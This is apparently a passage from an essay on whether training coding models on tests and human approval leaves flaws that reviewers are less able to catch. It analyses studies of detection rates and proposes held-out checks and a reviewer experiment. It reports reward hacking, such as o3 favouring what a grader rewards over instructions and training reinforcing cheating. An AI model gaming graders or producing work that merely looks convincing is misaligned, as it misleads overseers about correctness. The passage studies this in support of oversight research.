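Defenders of the coding studies can reasonably reply that developers already train coding models to pass tests and to please the people who rate them. Participants in recent studies therefore used models that had been optimized this way for some time, and any resulting flaws should already affect the results. On this view, lowering the measured detection rates to allow for selection would count the same effect twice.

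Some evidence supports the first part of the reply. Rogero lists user ratings and passing tests among the measures developers commonly train on, and cites findings from the developers of the Qwen models that training can reinforce successful cheating. In an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 model strongly favored what a grading program would reward over people's instructions when the two conflicted, and did so more as training progressed.

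The strength of the reply depends on where the flaws in each study came from. The early Codex models had learned mainly by predicting existing code, so the selection pressure that the reply describes probably had little effect on the flaws in Perry and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o and Gemini were under more of this pressure, but the experiments with them compared finished programs and didn't measure how many of the model's flaws people caught. The coding-agent experiment came close to measuring this, but the researchers had planted its defects. Training may have influenced how the agent described its work, but it didn't determine which defects participants had to find, so the 39% repair rate reflects little of this selection pressure.

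The assertion experiment is a partial exception. Kaufman and colleagues used assertions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which their developer had trained on human feedback, and participants approved about half of the wrong ones. But the experiment didn't compare these models with versions from before that training, so participants might have done just as badly with accidental mistakes.

The kind of check also matters, because a model trained to pass tests will tend to keep the flaws that tests miss. This is a bigger problem for participants and developers who treat passing tests as proof that code is correct than for a reviewer who reads the code and asks what the tests left out. Wen and colleagues used a reward that closely matched their evaluators' habits, which may be close to the worst case. Commercial developers can use many more tests and better graders, so their models may have fewer flaws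 overall, but a larger share of those flaws may be ones that only unusual checks would reveal.

Overseers of advanced AI could face errors that are more strongly shaped by optimization than the ones programmers face now. Bowkis and colleagues expect training for approval to leave mainly the research errors that reviewers miss. A test suite for a billing program covers much of what its users want, so training against it removes many real bugs. A busy researcher's approval may be much weaker evidence that a safety assessment is right. The reply is therefore fairly persuasive about applying recent studies to similar coding tools, but much less so for work that people judge by how convincing it looks.

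A company can limit the problem by keeping some checks out of training. In the invented example, suppose the company uses a separate check only after ordinary review, and it catches half of all flaws, easy or hard. Total detection after one round of selection would be about 61% instead of 23%. The separate check would have to be different in kind, because new tests of the same sort may not help. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model had not seen the evaluators' own tests, but its wrong programs still passed them. The company would also have to avoid using the separate check to choose between models, since that would be another form of selection.

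Researchers could measure the effect on human reviewers without training a model. They could collect wrong programs from a current coding agent, mix them with correct ones, and have a group of reviewers judge them. A second group would then judge the wrong programs that the first group had approved, mixed with the same proportion of correct ones. If the second group caught nearly as large a share of the wrong programs as the first, the flaws would differ little in how hard they are to catch, and one round of selection would do little harm. If it caught a much smaller share, the first group's average would overestimate how often reviewers would catch flaws from a model trained on their approval. Even this result could understate the problem, because training can produce kinds of flaws that were not in the original collection.
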